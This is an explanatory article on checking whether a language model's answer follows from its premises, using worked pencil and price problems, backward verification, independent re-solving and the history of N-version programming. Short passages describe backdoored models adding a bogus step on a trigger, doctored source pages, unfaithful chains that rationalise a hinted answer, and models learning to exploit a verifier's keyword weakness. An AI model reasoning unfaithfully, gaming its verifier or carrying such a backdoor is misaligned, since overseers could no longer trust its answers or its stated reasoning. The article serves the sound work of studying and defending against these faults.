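# Checking whether a language model's conclusion follows from its premises: working backward and solving again

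## What it means for a conclusion to follow, and where a model's reasoning can break

Most current large language models write out some working before they give an answer. The working should lead from what the question states to what the model concludes, but sometimes it does not. The model may have made an ordinary mistake, or someone may have tampered with its input or its training. In both cases, the reasoning can read fluently even though the question does not support the conclusion. Researchers try to catch this by testing the working step by step, by working backward from the answer to the question, or by solving the question again from scratch and comparing answers. How much each method helps depends on the fault.

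A small word problem can illustrate the terms. Pencils come in boxes of 12. Maria buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she have left? Premises are statements that the reasoning takes as given. Here they are the three stated quantities and the unstated assumption that Maria had no pencils to begin with. In other tasks, a premise may be a fact that the model has retrieved from a web page or a database. A model might write that 4 × 12 = 48 and that 48 − 9 = 39. Those steps are the reasoning chain, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. The 39 that the model then reports is called the candidate answer because it is still being checked.

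### Validity, truth and faithfulness

In logic, a conclusion follows from its premises when the argument is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. If the premises are also true, the argument is sound. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion. In an example from the philosopher James Pryor's *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, the premises that all cats are reptiles and that Bugs Bunny is a cat validly imply that Bugs Bunny is a reptile.

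A true conclusion does not show that the argument for it was valid. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* gives the example "some states are tyrannies, all dictatorships are tyrannies, so some dictatorships are states". All three statements are true, but the last does not follow from the other two. Something similar happens in arithmetic when errors cancel. A model that computes 4 × 12 = 46 and then 46 − 9 = 39 gets the right answer from two wrong steps.

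Much everyday reasoning is not meant to be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* contrasts deductive arguments with inductive ones, whose premises make the conclusion very likely without guaranteeing it. Whether a conclusion follows has a definite answer in mathematics and logic puzzles, but a much less definite one in medical diagnosis, for example.

With language models, we also have to ask whether the written chain produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes it as influence that runs from the prompt through the chain to the answer. In an unfaithful case, the model answers straight from the prompt, and the chain only justifies an answer it would have given anyway. Reading the chain can't always reveal this because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*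 (2026) points out, a perfectly consistent chain fits both genuine step-by-step reasoning and an explanation after the fact. That paper's stronger definition therefore relies on intervention, which means changing a step and checking whether the answer changes with it. This is a practical concern, since *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

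Any one of these properties can hold without the other two, and Maria's pencils can show each case.

Suppose a shop's web page wrongly gives the box size as 10, and the prompt also contains a user's guess of 31. The model adopts 31 because of the guess, then writes that 4 × 10 = 40 and 40 − 9 = 31. These steps are valid, but they rely on a false premise and had no part in choosing the answer.

Now suppose the page gives the correct 12 and the user guesses 57. The model again works toward the guess, writing 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 + 9 = 57, when it should have subtracted the 9. All the premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

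A chain can be faithful even if its premise is false and its arithmetic is wrong. Suppose the model doesn't guess this time but again uses the wrong box size. It miscalculates 4 × 10 as 50, subtracts 9 and reports 41, and these steps are how it actually reached that answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging the faithfulness of individual chains, counts such a chain as faithful because it records the model's actual reasoning, even though that reasoning is flawed.

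Faithfulness arguably matters least of the three when the only concern is the current answer, because a valid chain from true premises guarantees its conclusion, whatever caused the model to write it. It matters more when someone wants to use the chain to predict what the model will do on the next question, or to find out whether something other than the stated premises is influencing the model.

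### Four places where a fault can enter

Reasoning can break as early as the premises. A premise can be false by accident, because the model misread a number (10 for 12) or used an out-of-date catalogue page. It can also be false because someone edited the page, expecting models to retrieve it. Every step after the false premise may still be valid. A second solver that goes back to the original text will probably correct a misreading, but it will take the same false premise from a doctored page.

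Reasoning can also break in the steps, when a model makes an arithmetic error, drops a condition, or applies a rule where it does not hold. Someone can also cause a faulty step deliberately, by inserting a false line into a half-finished chain or by planting a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a model or its prompt until a trigger switches it on. A backdoored model could solve ordinary questions correctly but add one bogus operation whenever the trigger appears. Accidental errors can occur at any step, but a tamperer can choose a false step that reads plausibly.

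A model can also make an error between its last reasoning step and its answer, which is easy to overlook. For example, the steps may lead to 39 while the model reports 48, perhaps because 48 also appeared in the text. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats this mismatch as a separate failure from steps that had no influence on the draft's conclusion. An attacker who makes a model change only its final answer leaves every step correct, so a reader who checks only the steps will find nothing wrong.

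The last place where a failure can occur is the verifier, the model or program that accepts or rejects a candidate answer or step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers that supply the reward when a model learns by trial and error. Honest failures are often mundane. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and in one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. As for deliberate failures, the survey reports that some language-model judges approve responses that contain no solution if they have the right surface features.

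A sound verifier can also fail if it is given the wrong thing to verify. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a single-author preprint with deliberately modest experiments, describes a checker that handled all 42 test cases correctly. In use, the language model under test passed it the wrong subproblems, and the checker never received the final answer.

Honest mistakes and tampering are worth distinguishing even when they produce the same wrong answer, because a verifier's record on one may be a poor guide to its record on the other. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors, which depend on nothing in the response except whether it is right, from systematic errors, which depend on some property such as its format or a keyword. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, against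 75.85% with clean verdicts, though another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a different experiment, on simple arithmetic tasks, the verifier wrongly accepted any response that contained a particular word. The model learned to produce the word, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

In that last case, the experimenters built in the weakness, but ordinary training found it with no further tampering. Honest and deliberate faults are therefore harder to separate at the verifier than elsewhere. A weakness that does little harm on ordinary mistakes becomes serious once a person or a training process selects for it.

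### Three checks and their ancestor

The ideas behind the checks are much older than language models. In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya (1945) gave students a list of questions to ask when solving a problem. The final stage, "Looking back", includes "Can you check the result?", "Can you check the argument?" and "Can you derive the result differently?" These questions are close to the modern methods but don't match them exactly.

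Checking the argument corresponds to the step check, which tests whether each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. For Maria, the verifier checks whether 4 boxes of 12 make 48, and then whether giving away 9 leaves 39. If every step is correct, including the last, then so is the whole argument. But Pólya warned against mere repetition, because people tend to make the same mistake again if the circumstances have not changed, and a model that rereads its own chain is in much the same position. He advised changing the order or grouping of the steps, or going straight to the weakest point.

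The backward check assumes the candidate answer and tests whether the original premises are satisfied or can be recovered. One way to do this is to hide a number from the question. Suppose Maria bought 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gave away 9, and the candidate answer is that she has 39 left. The check hides the 4 and solves for the number of boxes. Since (39 + 9) ÷ 12 = 4, the result matches the hidden number. A wrong answer of 57 would give 5.5 boxes, and the verifier should reject it. Pólya's own suggestions for checking a result were mostly different. They included comparing it with common sense (he mentions students who calmly report a boat 16,130 feet long) and trying a formula on special cases. A closer precedent is his method for inventing new exercises, in which the old unknown becomes a given and one of the old givens becomes the unknown. For example, after finding the diagonal of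 a box from its three sides, one can ask for the height given the diagonal and the other two sides.

In independent re-solving, the verifier solves the question without seeing the earlier chain or answer, then compares results. A second solver might take Maria's 9 pencils out of one box, leaving 3, and add the 36 in the other three boxes. Pólya compared a second proof to touching an object after having seen it. The comparison depends on the two routes being different enough that one error is unlikely to spoil both. The method is therefore weak against shared errors, which are mistakes that both the first solution and the check make.

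In the pencil problem, if the chain ends at 39 but the model reports 48, checking only the steps misses the error. Working backward catches it by giving 4.75 boxes instead of 4, and solving again catches it by giving 39. If the verifier instead uses the same altered problem as the model, with 10 pencils in a box, all three checks accept the answer 31. The steps are valid, (31 + 9) ÷ 10 gives 4 boxes, and solving again also gives 31. None of the checks establishes that the premises are true or directly tests whether the chain produced the answer.

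### Two error rates, and what an acceptance is worth

A verifier can make a false acceptance, where it accepts a wrong answer or step, or a false rejection, where it rejects a right one. Papers often report the complements of these error rates. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the true positive rate, which is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A true positive rate of 90% therefore means a false rejection rate of 10%, and a true negative rate of 80% means a false acceptance rate of 20%.

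Neither rate is what a user most wants to know, which is the chance that an answer is right given that the verifier accepted it. That also depends on how often the solver was right in the first place. Write *p* for the share of candidate answers that are right, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

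If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the verifier accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones. About 87% of the accepted answers are then right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between this figure and the solver's unaided accuracy the verifier gain, which here is about 27 percentage points. But the verifier also rejects 38 answers, 6 of which were right.

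How bad that is depends on the use. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and losing one is a serious setback. It therefore caps false rejections and, within that limit, filters out as many wrong candidates as possible before human experts review the rest. Rarity also lowers the chance that an accepted candidate is right. With the same verifier but only 5% of candidates right, that chance is about 19%.

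The two rates also vary with the problem and the solver. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers, and found that verifiers recognise right answers more reliably on easy problems and that strong solvers' mistakes are harder to detect than weak solvers' mistakes. Suppose a better solver gets 80% of answers right, but the verifier now accepts 40% of its mistakes. Accepted answers would be right 90% of the time, compared with the earlier 87%, but the verifier would have contributed only 10 points.

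Suppose tampering raises the false acceptance rate in the original example from 20% to 90%. The verifier then accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 36 of the 40 wrong ones, so 60% of the answers it accepts are right. Since 60% of all the answers were right before any checking, acceptance carries no information. Gupta and Joshi express the same point through the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (their term for the false acceptance rate), which falls from 0.7 to zero with the tampering. If this difference were negative, an acceptance would be evidence against the answer.

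The survey reports false acceptance rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but it describes this as an upper bound, for inputs that researchers found by searching the judge's own likely outputs. More realistic versions of the attack reached 27.5% to 58% on judges built on Meta's Llama models and at most 23% on judges built on Qwen and Gemma models. If every wrong answer in the pencil-and-paper example carried an attack that worked 58% of the time, about 70% of accepted answers would be right. If the attack worked 23% of the time, about 85% would be right, only slightly less than without an attack.

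## What logic predicts when you work backward from the answer

The backward check has a precedent in Greek geometry. In Book VII of his *Mathematical Collection*, Pappus of Alexandria described a method with two parts, analysis and synthesis (given in English in MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry*). In analysis, which Pappus called "solution backwards", the geometer assumes the thing to be proved and works from it until reaching something already known. In synthesis, the geometer reverses the steps, starting from what is known and ending with a proof.

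An assumption that leads by valid steps to something false must be false, because valid steps can't lead from a true statement to a false one. Pappus claimed that analysis also shows an assumption is true if it leads to something true, but this doesn't always hold. For example, squaring both sides of −3 = 3 gives 9 = 9, which is true even though the assumption is false. Squaring removes the sign, and no valid step leads from 9 = 9 back to −3 = 3.

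The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* calls this the problem of reversibility and describes two defences of Pappus. Jaakko Hintikka and Unto Remes argue that the Greek word often translated as "consequences" means something closer to things that go together. Other readers keep "consequences" but insist that every step must work in both directions. That would explain why the method also needs a synthesis, which shows that the steps do reverse. The historian Thomas Heath, in *From Aristarchus to Diophantus*, also wanted each step to be "unconditionally convertible", so that A and B follow from each other.

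Aristotle saw this difficulty centuries before Pappus. He wrote in the *Posterior Analytics* (translation on the Logic Museum site) that this kind of working backward would be easy if false premises never led to true conclusions. He thought premises and conclusions imply each other more often in mathematics than in debate, because mathematicians reason from definitions. If he was right, backward checks should work better on equations than on everyday questions, where many different situations can lead to the same conclusion.

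### The check as an equation

Suppose a question has premises $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and *f* is the calculation it calls for, so that the right answer is $f(p_1, \dots, p_n)$. A model proposes a candidate answer *a*. The verifier hides one premise, $p_i$, puts an unknown *x* in its place, and solves

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_{i-1}, x, p_{i+1}, \dots, p_n) = a$$

It accepts *a* if $x = p_i$. For Maria's pencils, hiding the 4 boxes gives 12*x* − 9 = *a*.

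*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that is harder to solve forward. Three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the question asks for the smallest. The verifier hides the 69. If the smallest number is 21, the three numbers are 21, 23 and 25, and their sum is 69, which matches the hidden number. If the smallest is 23, the sum is 75, so the verifier rejects 23. Adding three known numbers is easier than finding three unknown ones, which is one reason to work backward.

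Suppose the verifier solves the equation perfectly. If it finds $x = p_i$, then $p_i$ satisfies the equation, so $f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = a$ and the candidate is right. A perfect solver therefore never accepts a wrong answer, whatever *f* is.

The verifier can still reject a right answer. When *a* is right, $p_i$ is always a solution, but there may be others, and the solver may report one of those. This can't happen if *f* is one-to-one in $p_i$, meaning that different values of $p_i$ always give different answers when the other premises stay fixed. In that case, the verifier accepts *a* exactly when *a* is right.

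Jiang and colleagues found that language models recovered the hidden number only about twice as often from right candidates as from wrong ones. A perfect solver would never recover it from a wrong one. Some of these false recoveries could be guesses, since a model can fill in "a week has *x* days" without using the candidate.

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a true-or-false version of the backward check, in which the model sees all the premises together with the candidate answer and judges whether they are consistent. Logically, this version has the opposite weakness, because a wrong answer may satisfy every condition the verifier tests, unless those conditions are enough to single out one answer. A candidate that fails a condition must be wrong, since a right answer satisfies every condition in the question.

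### A hidden premise that does not matter

Hiding a number helps only if the answer depends on it. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the question asks what she earned over the weekend. The right answer is 13 × (10 + 3) = $169. If the verifier hides Friday's 9 hours, the equation is 169 = 169, with no *x* in it, so any number of hours fits, not just 9. If the candidate answer is wrong, no number fits. A solver that could reply "any number" or "none" would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the check requires a particular number.

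The check could easily favor the wrong answer. Asking for *x* suggests that *x* can be worked out, so a model might count Friday as part of the weekend. Starting from the right answer, it would compute 169 ÷ 13 = 13 hours, subtract 10 and 3, and get 0 hours for Friday instead of 9, so the verifier would reject the answer. The wrong answer that includes Friday's pay is 22 × 13 = $286. Working backward from it gives 22 hours in all, and subtracting 13 leaves 9, so the verifier would accept it.

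Weng and colleagues deal with irrelevant numbers by hiding each number in turn, so that the check doesn't depend on one unlucky choice. Jiang and colleagues do the same, and argue that an irrelevant number probably can't be recovered from any candidate answer, so it should hardly affect which candidate lets the model recover the most numbers. That seems reasonable if the number is equally hard to recover from every candidate, which might not be true in Dana's case. The argument also assumes several candidates to rank. A verifier that checks only one answer, and requires every number to be recovered, will count an unrecoverable irrelevant number against a correct answer.

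Another option is to choose the hidden premise more carefully. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, prompt the model to identify a key condition, then hide it. This should avoid hiding many irrelevant numbers, but it depends on the model correctly identifying which premises matter. A model that wrongly counted Friday's hours the first time could well choose them as the key condition.

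### Many premises, one answer

*Fill in the Blank* (2023), which studies backward reasoning on word problems, defines the task as finding the unique value of a number that has been blanked out. But in many questions, more than one value fits the blank. Suppose a question asks how many boxes of 12 Maria needs to pack her 39 pencils. The answer is 4. If the verifier hides the 39, any number from 37 to 48 fits, because that many pencils would also need 4 boxes. A solver that picks one of these twelve numbers at random will miss 39 eleven times out of twelve, and the verifier will then reject a right answer.

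Yes-or-no questions are even harder to work backward from. If the question is whether Maria, who bought 4 boxes of pencils and gave away 9 pencils, has more than 30 left, the answer is yes. It would also be yes if she had bought 5 boxes or more, so the 4 can't be recovered from the answer.

One fix is to put the original number back and ask only whether it fits the proposed answer. With a perfect solver, this works for any *f*, because the original premise always fits a right answer and never fits a wrong one. But checking that 39 pencils need 4 boxes means solving the original question again, with the proposed answer supplied. Hiding the 39 forced the verifier to produce a number it hadn't been given. When nothing is hidden, a model can accept the proposed answer without calculating anything.

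Jiang and colleagues run into the same problem when they extend their method to words. One task is to join the last letters of "Whitney Erika Tj Benito", which gives "yajo". If the verifier hides "Erika", the model can tell from the candidate answer only that the missing word ends in *a*. So they give the model a choice between "Erika" and "Dqhjz", a nonsense word made by shifting each letter of "Erika" back by one. This makes false rejection less likely but weakens the protection against false acceptance. The wrong answer "yaji" also has *a* in second place, so it also leads to "Erika". No word in the blank could produce "yaji", because "Benito" ends in *o*, but a forced choice gives the model no way to report that. A model might also pick "Erika" simply because it is a name.

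A score can reduce the problem. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a language model that processes text in reverse order, and uses it to score a response by how probable the original question is given that response. For the packing question, an ideal scorer might start by treating every number of pencils as equally likely. Given the answer "4 boxes", it would assign 39 a probability of one twelfth, because twelve different numbers of pencils lead to that answer. Given the wrong answer "3 boxes", it would assign 39 a probability of zero. The right answer scores higher, but its low score is a problem if a verifier uses a single pass mark for all questions, because a right answer to a rounding question will score much lower than a right answer to a subtraction question.

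### An answer that fits but is not the one asked for

Suppose a model is asked for the largest two-digit multiple of 7 and answers 91. A verifier that tests the conditions one at a time will find that 91 has two digits and that 91 = 7 × 13, and may well accept it, even though the right answer is 98.

The missing condition is the word "largest", which compares the answer with every other two-digit multiple of 7. Confirming that 91 is a two-digit multiple of 7 doesn't show that it is the largest. The verifier also has to check the multiples that follow. The next one, 98, still has two digits, and the one after that, 105, has three, so the correct answer is 98. Questions that ask for every solution have the same problem. If a question asks which integers have a square of 9, the answer 3 passes when the verifier squares it, even though −3 is missing.

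Pappus's difficulty also arises here, because a valid step may not hold in reverse. If 98 is the largest two-digit multiple of 7, then it is a multiple of 7. But a multiple of 7 need not be the largest one with two digits, since 91 is also a multiple of 7.

Hiding a number from the problem can expose a wrong answer if the verifier keeps "largest" in the equation. Suppose the problem is to find the largest two-digit multiple of 7, and the candidate answer is 91. With the 7 hidden, the solver must find an *x* whose largest two-digit multiple is 91. The only solutions are 13 and 91, so a perfect solver never returns 7, and the verifier rejects the candidate. But the verifier may also reject the correct answer, 98. The largest two-digit multiple of *x* is 98 when *x* is 2, 7, 14, 49 or 98, so a perfect solver could return 2 instead of 7. If the solver drops "largest", 7 becomes a possible solution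 for both candidates, and the wrong answer can pass.

### The same misreading in both directions

So far the verifier has mostly understood the question, but it can also make the same mistake as the model it is checking. Suppose a price of 100 rises by 50%, and then by 50% again. The second rise applies to 150, so the final price is 225. A model that adds the percentages gets a single rise of 100% and answers 200. The verifier hides the starting price and works backward from 200 to find it. If it also adds the percentages, it halves 200, gets 100, and accepts the wrong answer. A verifier that reads the question correctly divides 200 by 1.5 twice, gets about 88.9, and rejects the answer.

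Hiding a different number doesn't help if the verifier still misreads the problem. If the verifier hides the percentage, it divides a total rise of 100% by two and recovers 50%. On the correct reading, two equal rises that take 100 to 200 would each be about 41.4%.

The algebra shows why. Let *g* be the calculation that the first solver carried out, and *h* the calculation that the verifier inverts. The candidate is $g(p_1, \dots, p_n)$, and the verifier looks for an *x* that makes *h* produce the same value. If *h* is one-to-one in the hidden premise and the solver makes no slips, it recovers $p_i$ exactly when *g* and *h* give the same answer on the original premises. Neither of them has to equal *f*. The price example has four possible outcomes:

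| First solver | Candidate | Verifier | Recovered price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly | 225 | Reads correctly | 100 | Accepts a right answer |
| Reads correctly | 225 | Adds the percentages | 112.5 | Rejects a right answer |
| Adds the percentages | 200 | Reads correctly | 88.9 | Rejects a wrong answer |
| Adds the percentages | 200 | Adds the percentages | 100 | Accepts a wrong answer |

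In this idealised case, a backward check gives the same verdict as solving the question again and comparing answers. Any advantage must come from how models work in practice. The backward calculation may be easier, or turning the question around may make a model less likely to repeat its mistake.

Jiang and colleagues give a real example in which only the verifier misreads the problem. A class has 50 students, of whom 10 like baking, 5 like basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. Twice as many like music as like basketball, so 25 like video games. Weng and colleagues' method first has a model rewrite the question and its answer as plain statements. Here, the rewrite said that twice as many students like *video games* as basketball, which would make 10, and then that 25 students like video games. No class size can satisfy both statements, so the right answer can't lead back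 to 50. Jiang and colleagues avoid this kind of error by leaving the question unchanged and adding a fixed sentence that supplies the candidate answer.

A verifier may also interpret a wrong answer in a way that makes it correct. In another of their examples, Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the question asks how much money she found. The reference answer is 1.9, in dollars. When the model worked backward to recover the hidden 4, the wrong candidate 190 got 57% of the successful recoveries and 1.9 got 43%. The model probably treated 190 as cents. Nineteen dimes are worth 190 cents, so it could recover the 4 correctly even though 190 is 100 times too large in dollars.

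*Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) applies a similar test to physics simulation. After a model predicts how a system will develop, the test runs the prediction backward and measures how far the result is from the starting point. If the backward calculation is the exact inverse of the forward one, every round trip returns to its starting point, however bad the prediction was, and the test "measures nothing". The model therefore has to learn the two directions independently. Even then, the paper treats a small gap as evidence that the prediction is accurate, not as proof.

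When a language model works backward, it does not exactly invert its forward reasoning, so it won't repeat every misreading. But it uses the same knowledge of what "weekend" or "rises by 50%" means in both directions, and if that knowledge is wrong, there is no logical reason why reversing the question should correct it.

### Why a pass supports the answer but not the steps

The verifier uses only the premises and the candidate answer, not the reasoning chain, so two chains that end in 39 get the same verdict, even if one is the earlier chain whose two arithmetic errors cancel. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to verify answers, and in one experiment they combine it with a separate check of the steps. *BiVerify* (2026) also combines backward and forward verification.

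A passed check can still contain a proof of the answer. The verifier computes 39 + 9 = 48 and 48 ÷ 12 = 4. In reverse, these steps are 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 9 = 39, a valid argument from the premises to the answer, which is what Pappus meant by synthesis. But this is the verifier's argument, and it is valid even if the model's own chain was nonsense, so a teacher who wants to show that chain to a class still has to check its steps.

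A rejection doesn't show where the model went wrong either. When the verifier rejects 57, the model may have added 9 instead of subtracting it, or it may have correctly reached 39 and then reported the wrong number, and the backward calculation is the same in both cases.

The reverse-order model in *LEDOM* is a partial exception because it scores the whole response, not just the final answer. *LEDOM* argues that steps with no basis in the original premises make the question harder to reconstruct, so they should lower the score. This could catch an invented fact, but it seems less suited to catching bad arithmetic. A response that includes "4 boxes of 12, less 9" and then miscalculates still contains most of what the reverse model needs to reconstruct the question.

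## How much agreement between two solutions is worth

If a second solver gets the same answer as the first, that seems like good evidence that the answer is right. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) traces this intuition to the old belief that two heads are better than one, and notes that Charles Babbage was probably the first person to recommend using two computers, by which he meant two people. If each solver gets 20% of problems wrong, we can multiply the two rates to conclude that both will be wrong on 4% only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure by one solver doesn't make a failure by the other any more likely.

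Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when they were considering N-version programming for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In this method, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. If the versions tended to fail together, the systems would be much less reliable than engineers would estimate by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

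### Why separate solvers fail on the same problems

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers have no contact with each other. Their argument applies equally to people or language models solving problems. For a large population of possible solvers, let *t*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen one fails on problem *x*. This chance is near 0 for an easy problem and near 1 for a very hard one.

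Take one problem, and choose two solvers separately. Each fails with probability *t*(*x*), and the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability *t*(*x*)². Averaging over all problems gives E[*t*²]. The variance of *t*, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread, is by definition E[*t*²] − (E[*t*])². Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

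The term (E[*t*])² is the 4% from the naive multiplication, and Var(*t*) is what the multiplication leaves out. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every problem is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. If difficulty varies, two solvers chosen in this way fail together more often than independent solvers would, even if neither copied the other and they didn't learn from the same bad textbook.

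They illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%, because seeing one coin land tails is slight evidence that the second condition holds.

The excess is small there because 40% and 60% are close together. Suppose instead that *t* is 0.05 on 80% of problems and 0.8 on the other 20%. The average failure rate is still 20%. Out of 100 problems, two solvers can expect these results:

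| Problems | Number | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (*t* = 0.05) | 80 | 72.2 | 0.2 | 7.6 |
| Harder (*t* = 0.8) | 20 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| All | 100 | 73.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

Both solvers fail on 13% of problems, more than three times the 4% expected if their failures were independent. Four fifths of the first solver's failures are on the harder problems, so when the first solver fails, the second has a 65% chance of failing too.

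If both solvers give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, they agree on 86 problems and are right on 73 of those, or about 85%. If their errors were independent but still matched whenever both were wrong, they would agree on 68 and be right on 64, or about 94%. One solver alone is right 80% of the time, so uneven difficulty has cut the verifier gain from 14 percentage points to 5.

The false rejection rate falls instead. The second solver now contradicts only 7 of the first solver's 80 right answers, or about 9%, compared with 20% if the solvers were independent. Uneven difficulty therefore makes solving again accept more answers, both right and wrong.

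The 85% is also an average over very different problems. On the harder ones, the solvers agree on an answer 13.6 times and that answer is right 0.8 times, so it has about a 6% chance of being right. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for radar readings but not for problems chosen by an adversary. An adversary can send only hard problems, or make an easy one hard with a doctored web page, which pushes *t* close to 1 among solvers that trust it.

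Adding more solvers may not help. In the same example, a majority of three solvers is wrong on 18.5% of problems, and a majority of five on 18.9%. As the number of solvers grows, the figure approaches 20%, because the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong on every hard problem. If the solvers failed independently, it would approach zero. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in some of the distributions they tried, where reliability improved up to a certain number of versions and then got worse.

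Even when no input defeats most solvers, assuming that they fail independently can make a majority vote look much more reliable than it is. In one of their hypothetical populations, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input defeats more than 10% of programs. Getting the majority's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas 5 would be enough if programs failed independently. They made up this distribution because nobody had measured a real one, but it shows that failures can be rare without being independent.

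### When two wrong answers match

The 85% assumes the worst about wrong answers. The formula counts every problem on which both solvers fail, but if one answers 57 and the other 48, their disagreement exposes the error. A false acceptance requires the same wrong answer twice. Let *c* be the share of double failures in which the wrong answers match. In the example,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.73}{0.73 + 0.13c}$$

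This is 85% when *c* = 1, about 92% when *c* = 0.5, and 100% when *c* = 0.

For a yes-or-no question, *c* is always 1, since there is only one wrong answer. A numerical question has many possible wrong answers, and different arithmetic slips will probably lead to different ones. But solvers who misread the question in the same way, such as by adding the two 50% price rises, will usually reach the same wrong answer.

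The 85% is also the worst case only for two solvers drawn separately from the population. Accuracy can be lower when one model is asked twice. The population is then the model's own possible attempts, and *t* is the share of them that fail on a given problem. A model with a settled misconception about a problem will fail on it nearly every time. In the extreme case, the model always fails on 20% of problems and never fails on the rest, so its second attempt fails exactly where its first did. If the wrong answers also match, the two attempts always agree, and the accepted answers are right 80% of the time, the same as with no check.

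### Deliberately different methods

Separate solvers can do better if they don't find the same problems hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to versions that programmers develop by different methods. If $t_A(x)$ and $t_B(x)$ are the chances of failure under methods A and B, the same derivation gives

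$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A t_B] = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$$

The covariance is positive if problems that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A fails 80% of the time on one fifth of problems and method B fails 80% of the time on a different fifth, and each fails 5% of the time everywhere else. Each still fails on 20% of problems overall, but both fail on only 1.75%. Even if their wrong answers always match, an answer they agree on is right about 97% of the time.

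The drawback is that the methods now disagree on 36.5% of problems, up from 14%, and B contradicts about 23% of A's right answers. A user who discards every answer on which the methods disagree will lose many right ones. A third method, or a person, could settle some of the disagreements.

Working backward may be one such method. If the backward calculation is hard for a model in different cases from the forward one, the covariance will be lower than for two forward solutions, though misreadings that affect both directions will limit the reduction.

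It is hard to know in advance whether two methods will fail in different places. Littlewood and Miller argue that different decisions during development are likely to produce different behaviour. For certain systems that need only one working version, they derive the best way to distribute methods among versions. For systems in which two out of three versions must be right, the only simple rules they found depend on conditions nobody could verify in practice.

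### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption. They gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that a common set wouldn't filter out shared faults.

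The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. For each case they compared 241 results, most of them intermediate, with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of cases. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, and on two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 125 cases with two or more failures. The test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

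Some of the faults show why. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but their programs compared numbers at limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. More than one programmer also missed a case when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points can be 0 or 180 degrees, and they checked for only one. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

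These mistakes are like misreading a word problem. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students did name surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Testing may also remove one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately shared.

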